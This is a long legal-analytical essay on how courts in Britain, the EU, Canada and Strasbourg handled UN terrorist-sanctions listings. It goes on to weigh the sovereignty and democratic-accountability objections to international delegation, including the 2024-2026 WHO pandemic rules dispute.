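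The judges had to decide what the Act's phrase "necessary or expedient" allowed ministers to do. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, applied the *principle of legality*, a British rule of interpretation under which general words in a statute do not authorise ministers to override basic rights. Parliament can override those rights only expressly or by necessary implication, so that its members notice what they are doing and answer for it. Lord Hope found no sign of this in the 1946 debates. Speakers discussed economic sanctions against aggressor states, and nobody mentioned coercive measures against people in Britain.

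He also objected that ministers help make the resolutions. If their power to carry them out had no limits, they could help make a rule in New York and then impose it at home. The case of the fourth man, Mohammed al-Ghabra, comes close to this. The Treasury froze his assets under the Terrorism Order in December 2006, and within days he learned that the UN committee had listed him as well. He found out only later that Britain had asked for the listing. Under the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* he could ask the High Court to set aside the Treasury's own decision, but he had no way to challenge the UN listing, which was enough on its own to freeze the same assets.

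All seven judges held the Terrorism Order unlawful. Most of them objected that Resolution 1373 covers people who commit or assist terrorist acts, but the Treasury had extended the Order to people it merely suspected of doing so. Lord Rodger thought a suspicion test was a reasonable way to carry out the resolution, since intelligence often arrives from abroad in fragments and a stricter test would miss much terrorist money. But he held that only Parliament could create a permanent power with such severe effects. He would have accepted a short-lived Order to meet Britain's UN duty at once, if Parliament replaced it with a statute as soon as practicable.

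### When the Order only copied the UN list

The Al-Qaida Order was harder to attack because it did exactly what the Security Council required. Six of the seven judges still struck down the clause that froze the assets of everyone on the UN list, because it left those people without any real remedy. A British court could check whether a man's name was on the list, but the Treasury argued that the committee's reasons for putting it there were irrelevant in domestic law. Lord Hope answered that Parliament had not used words clear enough to take away a person's access to a court. Lord Rodger added that Parliament could pass a statute in much the same terms as the Order.

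Lord Brown dissented on this Order. He wrote that the Council had stated precisely what Britain must do and that the 1946 Act plainly let ministers do it. He saw "no political cost" in doing what Britain had to do, so he could not see what a further vote in Parliament would achieve. Lord Rodger accepted that the vote might do politicians no harm, but he wanted elected members to decide openly whether to bring a system with these defects into British law. Lord Brown's reading fits the words of the Act better, since the Act covers "any measures" that the Council calls for. The majority's reading depends on what MPs could have foreseen in 1946.

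The fifth man, Hani Youssef, was an Egyptian who had lived in Britain since 1994. Another government, which refused to let Britain identify it, had proposed him for the list in 2005. By 2009 the Foreign Secretary had concluded that he no longer belonged on it and asked the committee to remove him, but several members would not agree. Because Britain copied the list automatically, the Treasury kept his assets frozen even though the British government wanted the sanctions on him lifted. His wife could spend money only on what officials classed as basic expenses, and for years she had to report every household purchase, including her children's.

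Ministers had earlier refused to involve Parliament. In 1999 a House of Commons committee examined an Order on Sierra Leone that arguably went further than the resolution it implemented, and asked that both Houses vote on such Orders in future. The government replied that Britain would break its UN obligations whenever Parliament rejected an Order.

After the judgment of 27 January 2010, the Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to delay the quashing of the Orders. It conceded that a delay would not make them lawful, but expected banks to keep the money frozen in the meantime. The court refused on 4 February, with Lord Hope dissenting. Lord Phillips wrote that the court should not lend itself to a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment".

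Ministers introduced a bill the next day. The Commons passed it on 8 February and the Lords on 9 February, and it became law on 10 February as the *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010*. It deemed the Terrorism Orders valid until the end of the year. Parliament then passed a permanent law, the *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010*, which gives people a full appeal to the High Court but keeps their assets frozen while they wait. The other main gain, according to a later UK government review, is that the Treasury must reasonably believe, not only suspect, that someone is involved in terrorism before it makes a final freeze. JUSTICE, a law-reform group that had intervened in the case, complained in *Terrorist Asset Freezing etc Bill House of Commons Committee Stage* (2010) that the permanent bill, as first introduced, was essentially the regime that one of the judges had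 called draconian.

Parliament did not vote on the UN list at this stage. An EU regulation already froze the assets of everyone on it, and in April 2010 the Treasury made its own regulations to enforce the EU rule. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 later gave express authority to copy the list. British sanctions regulations must now cover the people whom a Security Council resolution requires Britain to sanction by name, so Britain again copies the list automatically. Someone on the list can ask the Foreign Secretary to seek their removal.

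### Kadi and the right to an answer

By then, Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had also challenged the EU regulation in court. The UN added him to its list in October 2001, and the EU added his name to the regulation's annex and froze his assets. Kadi denied any link to terrorism, but the EU's lower court rejected his claim in 2005. According to Statewatch's *EU implementation of UN Security Council's terrorist list breaches fundamental rights*, the court held that member states had to comply with the Council's resolutions, so EU judges could not review a regulation that copied them. The only exception was *jus cogens*, the few rules, such as the ban on torture, that no treaty can override.

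The European Court of Justice (2008) overturned that ruling. It claimed to review only the EU's own regulation, not the Council's resolution. It held that every EU act must respect fundamental rights, and that an international agreement does not excuse the EU from this duty. The regulation failed this test because the EU had not told Kadi why he was listed or given him a chance to reply. Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro, who advised the court, had written that a genuine, independent UN tribunal might have relieved EU judges of the need to review such measures, but the UN offered only discussions between governments.

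The court required the EU to give Kadi its reasons when it froze his assets or soon afterwards, and then a real chance to contest them. It did not require a hearing before the freeze, because a warning would let people move their money. It also kept the regulation in force against him for three months so that the EU could correct the violations it had found.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, passed it to Kadi and considered his reply. In November 2008 it kept him on the list by amending the regulation, for the 101st time according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Commission v Kadi* (2013). Kadi sued again, and the lower court, by then called the General Court, annulled the decision in 2010. According to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*, the court thought the limited review the Commission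 proposed would be only "a simulacrum" of judicial protection.

The European Court of Justice (2013) upheld the annulment on narrower grounds. It found most of the reasons detailed enough for Kadi to answer, but after he answered them, the EU produced no evidence that they were true. The Court's rules are fairly lenient to governments. The EU has to support only the reasons that the person contests, one well-founded reason is enough to justify the listing, and judges can look at secret material without showing it to the person. Even so, the EU can fail this test through no fault of its own, because the evidence usually belongs to the government that proposed the name, which may refuse to share it.

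### Finding room in the resolution

Judges can also avoid a clash with the Security Council by reading its resolutions narrowly. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen born in Sudan, was visiting Sudan when his passport expired, and the UN committee listed him while he was there. He ended up living in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum. In April 2009 the Canadian foreign minister refused him an emergency passport. The government argued that the UN travel ban prevented his return and that he should take any complaint about his listing to the committee.

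In the Federal Court of Canada's *Abdelrazik v. Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2009), Judge Russel Zinn rejected both arguments. The travel ban does not require a state to keep out its own citizens, and he did not accept that it stopped a listed man from flying through other countries' airspace on the way home. The refusal therefore breached Abdelrazik's right under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms to enter Canada. Zinn sharply criticized the committee, writing that "the accuser is also the judge", because the government that proposes a name may also help decide whether to remove it. But he left the listing and Canada's sanctions regulations in place, and ordered the government to bring Abdelrazik home. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Abdelrazik Set to Return to Canada, as Government Retreats from Confrontation* (2009) describes how ministers gave way.

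The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, has used a similar method. In 2011 it ruled on the case of Hilal Al-Jedda, whom British forces had detained in Iraq for three years under a Security Council resolution. It presumed that the Council does not mean to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly and explicitly. The resolution did not expressly require detention without trial, so the court found that Britain had breached the Convention.

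*Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) tested the presumption against a resolution with much clearer wording. Youssef Nada, a businessman in his seventies when the UN listed him, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. Switzerland applied the UN travel ban, so for about six years he could hardly leave the enclave, even to see doctors or family. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the resolution expressly required states to keep listed people out, but found that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban and had not used it. Swiss prosecutors had closed their investigation of Nada in 2005 for lack of evidence, yet the government did not tell the UN committee until 2009. The Court found breaches of his rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy.

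*Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned the Swiss government's attempt to permanently confiscate the assets of Khalaf Al-Dulimi. A Security Council committee had listed him as the former head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services, and the Council had ordered states to transfer the assets of people on the list to a development fund for Iraq. Swiss judges checked only that his name was on the list. The European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to 2 that this denied him a fair hearing. It reasoned that unless a resolution clearly excludes judicial review, national courts must be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary.

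This is a much lighter check than *Kadi* requires. A government that could show some rational basis for a listing might pass it without proving any particular allegation. *Al-Dulimi* is stricter about timing, however. The hearing has to come before the transfer, because a state cannot easily recover money it has sent to a fund in another country, whereas it can lift a freeze if the person wins a later hearing.

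The governments that lost these cases could have kept most of the sanctions by doing more at home. Britain needed a clear statute, and the EU and Switzerland needed to let a judge review whether the person's listing was justified. Canada only needed to let its citizen enter, which the resolution already allowed. The British requirement resembles McGinnis's reading of *Medellín*, but he wanted Congress to speak clearly because the decision-maker is outside the country, whereas the British judges wanted clear words because the freezes were so severe. Lord Rodger accepted that ministers could still use the 1946 Act to ban trade with a whole country, although such a ban would also cost some exporters dearly.

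American judges have considered similar freezes in which the UN played no part, because the President's main order on terrorist assets came five days before Resolution 1373. In August 2009 a federal judge in Ohio held that the Treasury had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, by blocking the assets of the charity KindHearts during an investigation. An American challenging a freeze that did follow a UN listing could make the same argument, since a treaty cannot remove constitutional rights.

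### Do these rulings break the UN Charter?

The case against the rulings starts from Article 25 of the Charter, in which UN members promise to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. A country whose judges release frozen money breaches the Charter, and under international law it cannot use its own constitution as an excuse. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously ruled against Al-Jedda on this basis. In *Ahmed* three years later, the judges treated the European Convention as unavailable for the same reason and relied on British common law instead.

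There is also a practical argument for compliance, since an asset freeze works only if every country applies it. Otherwise, money will move to wherever the courts are most lenient. Judges also see less of the intelligence than the governments on the Council do, and they are poorly placed to decide what threatens international peace. If European judges may hold up a decision because its targets had no hearing, other governments can cite their own constitutional values when they would rather not sanction a trading partner. Lord Brown was thinking of the ravages of terrorism when he called compliance with the Council an imperative.

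Defenders of the rulings have several legal answers of varying strength. Lord Hope observed that Article 103 ranks treaties against each other and does not address rights under domestic law. A British judge may therefore enforce those rights, but Britain would still be in breach of the Charter. The EU's judges can say that the EU is not a member of the UN, but all of its member states are. The case note *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P* reads the 2008 *Kadi* ruling as placing the EU's core rights above even the Charter, which fairly describes its effect inside the EU. The Strasbourg presumption is the most satisfying legal answer, because a state that has read the resolution correctly is not in breach. It does not help where the Council has plainly excluded the courts, and the Swiss judges in *Al-Dulimi* thought the resolution before them left them no choice.

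In practice the rulings did little to interrupt the sanctions. The EU never unfroze Kadi's assets while he was on the UN list. The 2008 judgment gave the EU three months to respond, the Commission relisted him within that time, and the 2010 annulment did not take effect while the appeal was pending. The UN committee removed him in October 2012, nine months before he finally won in court. In Britain, Parliament revived the Terrorism Order six days after the judges quashed it. The patchwork of national exceptions that critics feared has mostly not appeared, though partly because judges were willing to wait and legislators acted quickly.

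### The Ombudsperson

The litigation also changed the UN's own procedure. The Security Council revised the way people can get off the Al-Qaida list three times in five years:

| From | Who puts the case for removal | How the committee decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A government, on the person's behalf | Every member must agree to remove the name |
| December 2006 | The person, through a UN office called the Focal Point that forwards requests | Every member must agree to remove the name |
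| December 2009 | An independent Ombudsperson, who gathers information, talks to the person and reports | Every member must agree to remove the name |
| June 2011 | The Ombudsperson, who also recommends keeping or removing the name | If she recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member votes to keep it or one refers the question to the Security Council |

The 2011 change matters most because it required consensus to keep a person on the list against the Ombudsperson's recommendation. Before then, removal required consensus, so one government could keep a person on the list indefinitely, as happened to Youssef. Afterwards, a government that opposed a recommended removal had to persuade all fourteen others or take the dispute to the full Council. The first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, was a Canadian who had served as a judge at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.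 Kadi got off the list through her office. In the office's first decade, the committee did not override any recommendation to remove a name.

Judges did not think the Ombudsperson's office amounted to a court. Lord Hope welcomed the new office in 2010, when it had no power to recommend anything, but wrote that there was still no effective judicial remedy. By the second *Kadi* appeal, the Ombudsperson had the stronger powers granted in 2011, and Advocate General Yves Bot, who advised the EU court, thought EU judges could therefore review listings less closely. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the judges disagreed and thought the remaining gaps made their own review more essential. The Ombudsperson cannot compel a government to share its intelligence, the listed person may never see the evidence, and a committee of governments still makes the final decision.

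The Office of the Ombudsperson gives listed people an independent review of their case and, in practice, a good chance of removal if the evidence is weak. This answers much of the complaint that nobody would listen to them, but they still have no judge whose ruling binds the governments that listed them. The office also serves only the list that now covers Al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on the Council's other lists, including the Taliban since 2011, must go through the Focal Point. The Council gave the Focal Point somewhat wider powers in 2024, but a single committee member can still block their removal.

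## The sovereignty objection

Some critics say that a country surrenders its sovereignty when its law follows an international body's decisions. A fair hearing for people on a sanctions list does not satisfy them, because they object to the Security Council giving the order at all. "Sovereignty" has at least four meanings in this argument, and an answer that works for one may not work for another.

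| What "sovereignty" means | The objection in that sense |
|---|---|
| Freedom from outside command | Outsiders can put the country under duties it did not choose |
| Supremacy of the national constitution | An outside decision can override the country's highest law |
| The power to change one's mind | A later legislature cannot undo what an earlier one agreed to |
| Control by the people | Citizens no longer make their own laws, even through representatives |

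Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, also treats sovereignty as a bundle of properties: authority to govern, supremacy, independence and territory. If sovereignty comes in parts, a country can give up some independence on one subject and keep the rest. Older writers such as Hobbes and Blackstone thought a sovereign's authority had to be absolute. On that view, any binding promise would end a country's sovereignty, and almost no country today would be sovereign.

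### Freedom from outside command

A sovereign state does not take orders from outsiders. A binding decision by an international body is such an order, so a state that has to obey one loses some of its sovereignty.

The classic reply comes from the 1923 *Wimbledon* case, decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's ICJ. Germany had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles opened the canal to ships of every nation at peace with Germany. The court held that Germany had not given up its sovereignty by accepting this duty, because the right to make binding agreements is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty", much as the ability to sign contracts is part of an adult's freedom.

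Hathaway applies this reasoning to international bodies. States give them authority by consent and in most cases can take it back. A state is therefore not under outside control "in any meaningful sense", since it obeys the body only for as long as it agrees to. Her example is the World Trade Organization, which any member may leave. Bradley and Kelley add that some of the authority never belonged to any single state. A government could never judge its own dispute with a neighbour impartially, so it gives up no such power by setting up a court to do it.

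But the *Wimbledon* judges were discussing a promise to do, or not do, "a particular act". Germany knew in 1919 exactly what it would have to allow, whereas a government that joins a body with the power to make future decisions agrees to a procedure without knowing what those decisions will be. Although *Wimbledon* is the leading case on consent, Germany had very little choice, because it signed under the threat of renewed war.

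Hathaway accepts this, and calls unintended consequences perhaps the most important source of tension between delegation and sovereignty. She cites the European Court of Justice, which ruled that European law overrides national law and that citizens can rely on it in national courts. The treaty provided for neither rule, and several governments objected, though some scholars doubt that member states were surprised. She answers that governments usually want the body to act independently, so they intended the independence even if they did not foresee the results.

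That answer is stronger when the grant is narrower. IEA members agreed in advance to cuts of 7 or 10 per cent and left little open except the date. The governments that signed the UN Charter in 1945 were thinking about embargoes on aggressor states, and it is a stretch to say that they chose to let a committee freeze the bank account of a man in London. The United States has less reason to object than most countries, because it can veto Security Council decisions. It is more exposed in bodies that decide by majority. For example, two-thirds of the parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the controls on listed chemicals, and the changes bind parties that voted against them.

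Weaker states also complain that they could not realistically refuse. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that Mexico joined NAFTA because, once Canada and the United States had a deal, staying out would have left Mexico worse off than if no deal had existed. Hathaway replies that most theorists call a proposal a threat only if refusing would leave a party worse off than it ought to be. By that test nobody coerced Mexico, because it had no right to stop its neighbours trading freely with each other.

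### Supremacy of the national constitution

In the United States this version of the objection is weak. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court considered an agreement with Britain that let American military courts try the families of servicemen stationed there. It held that a civilian wife accused of murder kept her constitutional right to a jury, because no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution. An international body's decision under a treaty cannot have more force than the treaty itself. The EU's judges protected the EU's own basic law in much the same way in *Kadi*.

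The Netherlands goes further in accepting outside law. Its parliament can approve a treaty that conflicts with the Dutch constitution if two-thirds of the votes cast in each house are in favour, and Dutch courts may not review whether treaties are constitutional. The sovereignty objection describes Dutch law accurately, but the Dutch constitution itself sets these rules.

France has the most developed test. The preamble to its 1946 constitution is still in force and accepts limits on sovereignty that are necessary for peace, provided other countries accept them too. The Constitutional Council, which can review a treaty before ratification, concluded that France may therefore join permanent international organisations with powers of decision. But if a treaty affects the "essential conditions" for exercising national sovereignty, France must amend its constitution before it can ratify the treaty.

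The Council applied this test to the Maastricht Treaty in April 1992. It objected to the single currency, which would take monetary and exchange-rate policy out of French hands. It also objected to a clause on visas for foreigners, because other governments could outvote France on visas from 1996. Under this reasoning, France can share a sensitive power with other states while it keeps a veto, but it must amend its constitution before giving up that veto.

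In December 1997 the French Constitutional Council went further in its decision on the Treaty of Amsterdam, which moved asylum, immigration and border control towards joint European decisions. After five years, the member governments could unanimously decide to switch to majority voting. Although France could have vetoed the switch, the Council found that the clause affected the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty, because the switch would not have required ratification by the French parliament and the Council could not have reviewed it. The Council thus turned the distinction between a fixed promise and a later decision into a legal rule.

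In January 1999 France's Constitutional Council examined the treaty creating the International Criminal Court. It objected, among other things, that the court's prosecutor could sometimes gather evidence in France without French judicial officers. France amended its constitution and ratified the treaty, as it had done with the Maastricht and Amsterdam treaties. The Council's test therefore works more as a demand for very deliberate consent than as a prohibition. It resembles the American argument about clear statements, except that French politicians have to change the constitution, whereas Congress would only have to state its intent explicitly in a statute.

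The Council also considers whether France can withdraw from a treaty. In 2005 it reviewed two treaties that abolished the death penalty in all circumstances. It found no constitutional obstacle to the European one, which allowed withdrawal. The United Nations one had no withdrawal clause, and the Council required a constitutional amendment because France could not have left even if an exceptional danger threatened the nation's existence. Neither treaty required France to obey anyone's later decisions on the subject, so the permanence of the commitment was enough to make an amendment necessary.

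### The power to change one's mind

American law leaves Congress free to stop following an international body's decision, as it did over Rhodesia. In 1966 the Security Council, with the United States voting in favour, ordered an embargo on trade with Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. The President made it a crime to break the embargo. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which stopped him from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while Americans could buy the same material from communist ones. The Soviet Union had supplied 60 per cent of America's metallurgical chromite in 1970, so the amendment covered chromite, and imports from Rhodesia resumed.

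Congressman Charles Diggs sued with other members of Congress. They were joined by exiled Rhodesians, a church council whose missionaries Rhodesia had deported, and the novelist Gore Vidal, one of whose books Rhodesia had banned. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit agreed that some of them had standing and that Congress had acted "in blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings". The plaintiffs still lost, because American courts follow a later federal statute over an earlier treaty, a rule the Supreme Court had settled in the 1880s.

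His lawyers argued that the UN Charter was different from an ordinary treaty, so Congress could override a Council resolution only by taking the country out of the UN. The D.C. Circuit found no evidence that the United States had joined on an "all-or-nothing basis". This finding matters more than the right to withdraw, because it means Congress can refuse a single decision while the country remains a member.

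GAO (1977), Congress's auditor, reported that as a result, American firms were importing Rhodesian chrome legally under US law but in breach of UN sanctions. In March 1977 Congress changed its mind for the second time in six years and let the President enforce the embargo again. The United States stayed in the UN throughout. The heading of the sanctions statute still mentions the "importation of Rhodesian chromium" in the copy of the *United Nations Participation Act* from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

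Congress has to be explicit if it wants to breach a treaty, because judges try to read statutes consistently with treaties if they can. In 1988 a federal judge in New York refused to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN under a new anti-terrorism law, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to violate the agreement on the UN's headquarters. A later statute overrides a treaty only in domestic law, so the United States can still be in breach internationally. The Security Council declared in February 1972 that laws like the Byrd Amendment were contrary to states' obligations, and the United States remained in breach until 1977.

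Other countries differ on whether a later statute overrides a treaty. British courts follow the later Act of Parliament. In 2015 the German Constitutional Court upheld a tax law that contradicted a treaty with Turkey, reasoning that in a democracy later legislatures must be able to reverse what earlier ones did. French and Dutch courts apply the treaty even against a newer statute. Their parliaments can escape a treaty rule only by renegotiating or leaving the treaty, or by amending the constitution, so the right to leave matters more in those countries.

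Withdrawing from the IEA can protect a country against an agency whose general conduct it dislikes, but not against a particular oil-sharing decision. Under the agency's founding agreement, a member must give 12 months' notice to withdraw but must begin cutting oil consumption within 15 days of a confirmed emergency. An American President could avoid such a decision faster, since the oil statute lets him decline to act.

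Some obligations also outlast membership. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, in 2016. A British oil company could still bring a claim against it the next year, because the treaty covers existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Leaving does not undo what a country has already done, such as sending confiscated money abroad.

The UN is also the hardest body to leave. Its Charter has no withdrawal clause, and most lawyers regard it as irrevocable. When a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the general rule is that a party may not leave on its own. Hathaway thinks treaties that states cannot leave conflict with sovereignty and are rare for that reason. She thinks states should insist on a withdrawal clause before joining, though she does not ask that leaving have no consequences.

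Governments often give up some of this power on purpose. Hathaway gives the example of two countries that agree on a border. They can build houses and roads near it, and keep few soldiers there, only because each expects the other to respect the line after its next change of government. Parties can't safely rely on an agreement that any of them can leave immediately.

### Control by the people

Critics who say "sovereignty" often mean self-government, so they care who inside the country gave the consent. Self-government is different from independence, since a dictatorship can be fully independent while its people have no say in how they are governed.

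Hathaway concedes that this complicates her argument. In the great majority of countries, the legislature approves treaties much as it passes statutes. The United States excludes the House of Representatives from approving treaties, so a President and 67 senators might obtain through a treaty what they could not get through Congress. Hathaway points to research on the International Monetary Fund, which attaches conditions to its loans. Governments are more likely to seek an IMF agreement when more people at home can block legislation. One explanation is that leaders want to use the conditions to force through changes that their opponents would otherwise stop.

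She proposes that the United States approve more of its international agreements by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it does with statutes. That would reflect the current majority better than McGinnis's treaty-only rule, but his rule makes it harder for a temporary majority to bind later generations.

Consent is weakest when neither house of Congress has voted. Zaring, in *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law*, traces the worry about international delegation to the idea that it removes the decision-maker "from the polity altogether". He describes how the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. warned the Coast Guard that the court's rule against agencies delegating to outsiders covers the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

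The people who consented to a treaty may also have been, in effect, a different people from those it now binds. By Hathaway's count, states have adopted entirely new constitutions 261 times since 1960, yet a new democracy inherits the treaties of the regime it replaced. She observes that old statutes and constitutions bind later generations too. The comparison is only partly fair, because citizens can amend their own constitution without asking other governments.

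### The WHO dispute, 2024 to 2026

All four senses appear in the dispute over two WHO texts. The organisation's members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024 and a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. Politicians have often confused the two. When the United States rejected the amendments, one congressman praised the government for standing firm against the Agreement.

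Critics had some reason for alarm at the start. In 2022 governments proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations and having states "undertake to follow" them in an emergency. Negotiators dropped both ideas. Members adopted the remaining changes by consensus, including a new "pandemic emergency" category for the gravest threats, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025).

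On 18 July 2025 the Trump administration rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. HHS said the changes would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". In a more careful accompanying statement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected to "undue influence" on American policy and interference by "unelected global actors". American officials have since rejected global governance of AI in similar terms.

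| What the US government claimed | What the amended Regulations provide |
|---|---|
| The WHO could order lockdowns and travel restrictions | WHO recommendations are still non-binding advice |
| Countries would have to adopt digital health documents | Health documents may be digital or not |
| The text could stifle scientific debate | Countries must build up their ability to communicate about health risks, including by addressing misinformation, but the WHO does not decide what anyone may say |
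| The WHO would gain a larger role in emergencies | The Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency, and the WHO has more to do in helping countries obtain vaccines and other health products |
| The amendments would bind the United States although it was leaving the WHO | They would have done so if the government had not objected by 19 July 2025 |

The claim about lockdowns is false, and although the claim about a larger role is true, a larger role in giving advice does not reduce anyone's legal power.

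The critics' best point, in the last row, is that changes to the Regulations bind every party that does not object in time, so a government can take on new duties by doing nothing, without any vote in its legislature. But a single letter was enough to refuse them. 9Colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* reports that Italy sent one dated the same day. The WHO's Director-General could only say that he regretted the American decision, in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*. A bill that the House passed in 2024 would require the Senate's approval for any WHO pandemic treaty. That addresses the problem of consent more directly than the warnings about lockdowns do.

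The Pandemic Agreement includes a clause written to answer the sovereignty objection. As IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* summarises it, nothing in the Agreement gives the WHO authority to direct national laws or make states take specific actions. The draft wording printed by the Irish news site Gript mentions travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns, but it is narrower than the summary because it applies to the WHO's Secretariat, including the Director-General, and does not mention the conference at which member governments will take decisions. In the copy kept by The World and Japan Database (2025), Article 4 lets the conference adopt only "guidelines, recommendations and other non-binding measures" on disease prevention and surveillance.

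Most of the Agreement consists of fixed commitments, which a legislature can read before it ratifies. Even these commitments are loose. Governments promise to draw up surveillance plans, for instance, but in accordance with domestic law and as their resources allow. One of the firmer duties is to have a policy on what terms publicly funded research contracts should include about fair access to the resulting medicines.

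Countries cannot ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. They missed their target of May 2026. In July, developing countries still feared that they would hand over samples with no guarantee of vaccines in return, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. By November, countries aimed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

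The United States has meanwhile left the organisation. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when Congress approved membership in 1948 it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and Rubio and Kennedy marked the end of membership in HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (2026), dated 22 January. The amendments mattered because the deadline for rejecting them fell within the notice period, six months before the departure took effect. The United States no longer has a vote on the WHO's future rules, but other countries' border and travel policies, which affect Americans, can still follow the WHO's advice.

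Several American states have passed sovereignty laws. A 2024 Louisiana law declares that the WHO, the UN and the World Economic Forum, a private foundation, have no power in the state, which was already the case. It also forbids state agencies to enforce their mandates. A state may refuse to lend its officials to a federal programme, but it cannot stop federal officials from carrying out a valid federal law, so Louisiana could not block a federal quarantine that relied partly on a WHO declaration. Florida's 2023 law is more useful. It bars public bodies and schools from adopting an international health organisation's policies unless state law, a state rule or an emergency order from the governor authorises them to, so Florida can still follow the WHO's advice if its legislature or a state official decides to.

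## The democratic-accountability objection

The democratic-accountability objection is that voters who dislike an international body's decision may be unable to find out who made it, and that the decision-maker may be a foreign minister or international official whom no election in their country can remove. This problem can remain even if Congress has clearly and lawfully given the body the power to decide, the United States can leave whenever it likes, and everyone affected gets a fair hearing. Those conditions would leave critics who rely on nondelegation or sovereignty with little to argue. They don't resolve the accountability objection, so critics who make it are not satisfied to hear that the delegation is constitutional or that Congress could repeal it.

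### From the voter to the vote abroad

In a parliamentary country, voters elect a legislature, which can dismiss the government. A minister in that government instructs the delegate who votes in the international body. In the United States, voters choose the President separately and he appoints the delegate, which shortens the chain of accountability but gives Congress less control over it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2022) treats such a chain as a legal requirement for EU power. It says there must be "a link of democratic legitimation" between voters and European public authority, and German voters can sue if they think it is missing.

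The chain of accountability between voters and an international decision can break in several places. Voters cannot punish a government for a decision they have never heard of, and few people follow committee meetings in Geneva or Vienna. A legislature may learn what a minister agreed to only after the vote. The person casting the vote in the international body may take instructions from another government or institution, and an official such as the WHO's Director-General declares an emergency without instructions from anyone. Even a delegate who follows instructions exactly may be outvoted.

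Voters can also blame the wrong people for an international decision, because the minister who carries it out can tell them that the country had no choice, even if his own delegate proposed it. In *Ahmed*, one of the men learned only later that Britain itself had asked the UN to list him.

### Why an international body may be harder to control

Economists call the loss that people suffer when someone acting for them pursues different aims an *agency cost*. McGinnis argues that international bodies impose higher agency costs than federal agencies do, partly because Americans know more about what happens in Washington than in Geneva. Like Ku, he points out that the President, Congress and the courts can restrain a federal agency but not an international body. Those controls also limit the influence of interest groups, which can capture an agency more easily than a legislature because a legislature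 is larger and more diverse.

McGinnis adds that people who work internationally tend to favour international decisions and wider powers for their own organisations. He also argues that authoritarian governments influence appointments, and that several governments sharing control of an official find it harder to discipline that official than a single government would. He bases these arguments on incentives and does not measure here how far international bodies have strayed from what governments wanted.

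The usual answer is that Congress can repeal the statute. McGinnis replies that Congress has time for only a few subjects and that a committee chairman can stop a popular bill, so an international body can make unpopular decisions as long as none is bad enough for Congress to overcome these obstacles. Congress also cannot rewrite an international scheme by itself. He imagines an Environmental Protection Agency whose head the President could not instruct or dismiss, although the President could abolish the whole Clean Air Act. That power would be "a blunderbuss rather than a scalpel", and the agency's head could mostly ignore it.

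The Byrd Amendment shows that Congress sometimes does have a scalpel, although the embargo on Rhodesia stayed in place for everyone else.

McGinnis applies this argument, like his treaty-only rule, only to decisions that bind directly in American law, because otherwise Congress or the President has to act and is responsible for the result. The argument therefore largely does not apply to the oil and sanctions statutes, but it does apply to the drug law that makes the Attorney General follow a UN vote. Edward Swaine doubts that this distinction matters so much, because an international duty already affects what a government does. A President who signs a sanctions order is clearly responsible for it, but he can also say that he had a duty to sign, which will persuade some voters.

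### Replies to McGinnis

Defenders point out that many domestic decision-makers are just as remote. Few Americans could name the company whose forecasts help to set the charge for the telephone fund. Members of Congress are only loosely responsible for any statute, because there are so many of them. This reply has weakened since McGinnis wrote in 2009. After *Slaughter* in June 2026, the President can dismiss the commissioners who run most regulatory agencies, so voters know whom to blame for what those agencies do. The Federal Reserve is still a good comparison, because its governors are still protected from dismissal and its decisions affect every borrower.

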